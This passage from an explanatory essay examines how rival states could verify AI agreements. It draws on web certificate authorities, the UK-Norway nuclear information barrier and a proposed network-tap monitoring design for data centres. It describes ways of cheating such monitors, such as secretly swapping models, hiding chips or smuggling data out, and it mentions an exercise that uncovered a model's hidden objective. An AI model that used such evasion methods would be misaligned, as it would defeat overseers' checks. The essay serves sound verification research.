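| The finding doesn't depend on who ran the test. | Separate teams with the same access reach the same conclusion about the same model. |
| The model resists people who search for failures. | Skilled attackers with a stated budget fail, and attackers after release need at least as much effort. |
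| The model behaves in use as it did in the test. | Its answers to test prompts match its answers to similar requests from real users. |
| The test predicts harm after release. | Forecasts that evaluators publish before release match later records of incidents. |

Researchers have begun planting dangers in models to test whether evaluators can find them. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. Such exercises can show how much access a method needs. But a planted danger may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training, so evaluators would have to succeed on many kinds of planted danger, including kinds they had never practised on.

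Evaluators can compare forecasts with incidents only for harms that happen often enough to provide data. They cannot wait for several AI-assisted pandemics to learn whether a biology test predicts them. To certify against the rarest and worst harms, evaluators will have to rely on planted dangers and controlled trials for much longer, so they should claim less in those certificates.

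## Whether rivals with no common authority can begin

Even a modest, well-supported certificate is no use to someone who rejects its issuer. Suppose the evaluator in the running example works for one state's institute, the developer answers to a rival state, and neither accepts the other's regulator or accreditation body. Peer evaluation among accreditation bodies can't help, because it works only for countries that accept the group as a whole. Secure hardware can't help much either, because its certificates trace back to a chip maker that one side regards as controlled by the rival state.

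Both the web and nuclear arms control required a way for strangers to establish initial trust. A 2026 design for monitoring AI computing draws on the nuclear experience.

### The list in every browser

When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a digital certificate, and the browser checks whether its issuer is on a list of approved issuers, called certificate authorities. Browser makers ship this list with their software, so people start relying on these authorities when they install the browser, even if they have never heard of them.

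Any issuer on the list could vouch for any website, so one careless issuer could endanger everyone. In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in but didn't disclose it. The fraud became public in late August because Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in record of the issuers Google used, warned a user in Iran. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

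Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs like those described earlier for AI models. An issuer submits each new certificate to the logs and gets back a signed promise to include it. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack such promises. The bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. An issuer can still create a false certificate, but browsers will reject it unless the issuer submits it to the logs, where anyone can see it.

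Rivals could adopt the logs, with each side keeping its own copy. The list is harder to share because someone has to decide who belongs on it. On the web, a few companies, most of them American, make that decision. In 2022, after sanctions stopped some Russian websites from renewing their certificates, Russia set up a national issuer. Chrome and Firefox didn't add it to their lists, so Russians had to switch to a domestic browser or install the issuer's certificate themselves.

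### A detector with two lights

Nuclear inspectors need a method that doesn't depend on a shared list. An inspector monitoring the dismantling of a warhead wants to know that a sealed container holds weapons material. Radiation measurements could help show this, but they could also reveal secrets of the weapon's design that the host must protect for its own security and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

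An *information barrier* is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed criterion and shows only whether the item passed. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes one that the two countries designed together. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container, and software checks them against the declared material. A green light means the material is there, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The device then deletes the data.

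Each side has reason to suspect a device the other built. The host could build one that shows green for an empty container, and the inspector could build one that secretly stores the measurements so they can be taken out of the building. Nobody could detect either trick from a single coloured light, so both sides have to be sure of the device before they use it.

Norway and Britain started with a joint design and built one prototype in each country, using ordinary commercial components in replaceable modules. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to swap any module, then take the removed one away and examine it. After the measurement, the inspector can examine every module except the one that processed the data, which is the one an inspector would most want to see. The inspector therefore has to check for tampering with that module beforehand, by examining duplicates.

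Random selection makes the duplicates useful. In a 2010 exercise, according to slides from the UK government (2012), the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. Suppose a host supplies ten supposedly identical devices and has altered one. The inspector picks three at random to dismantle. The chance that all three are sound is

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 7/10

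so the inspector has a 30% chance of finding the altered device. The inspector then uses one of the other seven for the measurement, and there is a 10% chance that it is the altered one. Altering two devices is the host's best strategy. It raises the chance of a successful cheat to about 13%, but the inspector then discovers the tampering more than half the time. A host that cares about its reputation would find these odds poor.

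The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises an altered device after taking it apart. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The layout stayed the same, and the change would have been hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

### What the UK-Norway exercises found

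In the first exercises, in 2008 and 2009, Norway and Britain swapped their real roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played inspectors from Luvania. The teams used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, this let them discuss every technical problem freely.

The inspectors used the barrier four times and got a green light each time. They sealed containers with glue that had glitter scattered randomly through it, photographed the pattern, and later compared that photograph with a new one. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations.

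They had not solved what they called the *initialization problem*. They could follow an object through the process, but no measurement could confirm that it was the declared bomb at the start. They also skipped authenticating the equipment the host supplied, which is the step that matters most between rivals.

The next exercise took place in December 2010 at a British nuclear weapons establishment. The host had orders to put security first and volunteer nothing. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments report that the Norwegian inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the building. They learned too little about the container to judge whether the seals or the detector would work, and they couldn't settle on an inspection strategy. The host and inspectors were military allies, so real rivals would probably do worse on a first visit.

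The barrier measured real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, and the team improved it and tested it again in 2014 on recognised standard samples. But Norway and Britain still called it a research tool in 2015, eight years after they began. They also found that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction was slow and elaborate.

Their most useful lesson for AI is to distinguish trust, a belief about another party's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Two states that barely trust each other can still be highly confident that they would notice cheating. The 2015 paper also warns that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake growing trust for confidence in the process.

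### Monitoring AI without a shared chip

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, writes that researchers in the nuclear field tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. He therefore wants the AI field to put much less effort into building a chip that both sides trust. In his design, each state relies only on its own computers, and both states watch everything that goes in and out.

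Suppose two states agree to run only models that have passed a specified set of tests. The host state owns a data centre, and the inspecting state wants to know whether the host is keeping the agreement.

1. A *network tap* copies the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. It hashes the traffic in small batches and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. The hashes commit the host to a record of what its machines did.

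2. The host checks the tap. A glass splitter gives it a copy of the outgoing signal, and it recomputes the hashes to make sure the tap is sending nothing else. The host also receives and re-emits the signal with its own equipment, which erases any message hidden in the timing or the light. A second splitter lets the inspecting state check that the host forwarded the hashes correctly.

3. The host keeps the original data and a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.

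4. Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random. The host has to feed the matching data into an isolated room inside its own facility. If it can't, it has failed the check.

5. The room holds at least three sets of computers with different hardware, software and suppliers. The host trusts one set, the inspecting state another and a third party the last. Each set reruns the work, compares the result with the record and checks whether the work was allowed.

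6. The sets of computers check one another's verdicts. If the verdicts match, a minimal result leaves the room, and both states see it. If they differ, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The two states jointly inspect only simple physical parts, such as the splitters, one-way links and enclosures. A basic splitter is made of fused glass fibres and has no logic in which to hide a trick. Both states can examine it under a microscope or send it to a laboratory.

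Rerunning a large model takes fast chips that neither state may fully trust. Cankaya proposes using such a chip to redo the computation while withholding the host's claimed answer from it, so that a corrupted chip can't forge a match. A small, simple device belonging to the state that relies on the check would then compare the two answers.

The rerun also has to reproduce the original result exactly, or rounding differences between honest runs would start a dispute. Cankaya thinks this is possible if the host records the type of hardware, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the machine processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment.

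The design protects the host's secrets better than the evaluator's. The host can monitor the line that carries the inspecting state's messages into the room, so an evaluator using secret cyberattack prompts would need an additional way to hide them.

### Readiness, cost and sampling

Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya calls his paper a working draft and invites corrections from experts, and the explainer *If you can't trust then verify* repeats his warning that many pieces still need extensive work. In principle, the design needs no newly invented hardware, and companies already sell network taps to stock exchanges and telephone companies. But the filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic does not yet exist in the hard-wired form he wants, and engineers haven't shown that simple splitters work on the very fast links inside training clusters.

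He wants the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors, and to take weeks or months to deploy. A prototype would have to show whether these design targets are realistic.

Random sampling should keep running costs low, because the number of checks depends on the confidence wanted, not on the size of the data centre. Cankaya calculates how a backup plan based on zero-knowledge proofs would perform at today's speeds for a fleet of 200,000 chips. If 100 chips produced proofs for a model of 13 billion parameters, a day without a failed check would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. He assumes that each proof covers a whole request of up to 2,048 tokens, which is a much more favourable reading of the zkLLM result than that of Jin and colleagues, who assume each proof covers a single token.

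The fleet in his example handles about 17 billion requests a day, so at that percentage nearly five million forbidden ones could go unnoticed. This might be good enough to rule out a large secret training run, but it is much less reassuring if the rule forbids help with cyberattacks, where a few hundred requests could do serious harm.

### How long the pieces might take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how hard each part of such a system would be to design and put into operation.

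| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with AI staff by international inspectors | High | Under 1 year |
| A register of AI chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Proof from a TEE that the tested model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Rerunning part of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
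| A data centre that both sides trust not to leak | Medium | 1–6 years |

"High" means the review found no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some invention is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The estimates assume political determination like that of the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the review reports low confidence in most of them. The estimates are best read as a rough order of difficulty.

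The easiest mechanisms rely on people. The review proposes interviewing them in neutral countries and guaranteeing their safety. An engineer who describes a secret project could reveal more than any network tap, although a state determined to cheat would try to stop such people from leaving the country.

### The case for starting and the case for doubt

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), one of the more hopeful assessments, finds that states could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that some facts are verifiable now or soon will be, including how much computing power a developer uses and whether it followed its safety-testing procedures.

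Optimists also point out that the system doesn't have to be perfect. A state that wants to cheat in secret has to get past every layer of checks every time, while the inspecting state needs to catch it only once. A reader who replied to the online copy of Cankaya's paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, says an early system only has to produce enough evidence to raise a warning. Gloria Z adds that companies are already building verifiable privacy into commercial products, so governments might not have to pay for all the basic technology. But those products rely on a chip maker's certificates, which rivals may refuse to accept.

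The most serious doubt concerns undeclared computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a network tap much like the one in Cankaya's design, but leaves undeclared computing outside its scope. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. Persbo and Bjorningstad ask how an inspector who has checked every declared warhead can be certain there are no others. A register of chips would help, but a state could keep using chips it had hidden before the register opened.

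False alarms are another difficulty. A failed check might mean cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If the inspecting state treats every failure as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, the host can cheat and blame the equipment. Cankaya wants both states to agree beforehand on steps for clearly establishing whether a failure was an error or malicious, but leaves open what those steps would be.

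The host also has reason for doubt, because its rival's computers process its most valuable data in the isolated room. According to Cankaya, a leak of even a few bits could matter, and the rival's machine could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer. He proposes a limit on such faults, beyond which an investigation would start. Either state could also build a copy of the system at home and practise attacking it in secret.

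The sceptics are right that no existing verification system could support an agreement whose violation could give one side a decisive advantage. The nuclear record suggests that building one will take longer than its designers hope. But this is a weak reason not to start, because a first trial can be small, involve no secrets and require neither side to believe the other. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, but neither commits them to verification.

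### What a first joint trial would have to show

Rivals could begin with exercises like those the UK and Norway held. A model with public weights could stand in for a secret one, as cobalt stood in for weapons material, and the evaluator could use retired prompts. The two states would jointly design the taps, build duplicates in both countries and choose at random which to install and which to dismantle. They would then swap roles to understand each other's concerns.

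The trial should first measure how often an honest system raises a false alarm. With 3,000 checks a day, a 0.1% error rate would cause about three disputes daily, and few agreements would survive that. The states should use those disputes to practise their procedure for deciding who or what was at fault.

Next, each side should test the safeguards by trying to cheat. The host's team might secretly answer one request in a thousand with a different model, which 3,000 reliable checks should catch about 95% of the time. The inspecting team might try to smuggle a planted password out of the isolated room. Somebody should also hide an altered device among the duplicates to test whether the specialists who take it apart can spot the change. If they can't, random selection gives much less protection than the 30% in the example.

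The trial should also report what the equipment cost, how much it slowed the servers and how long each side took to approve the other's devices. Norway and Britain found that approval took a lot of time even between friendly countries, so approval time may determine whether larger trials are practical.

Success would justify a second trial with a confidential model, but it would leave the initialization problem unsolved. The hash would show that the declared model was the one answering requests in the monitored building, but not that it was the host's most capable model. The host could be hiding a more capable one, since a model is much easier to copy and hide than a warhead.
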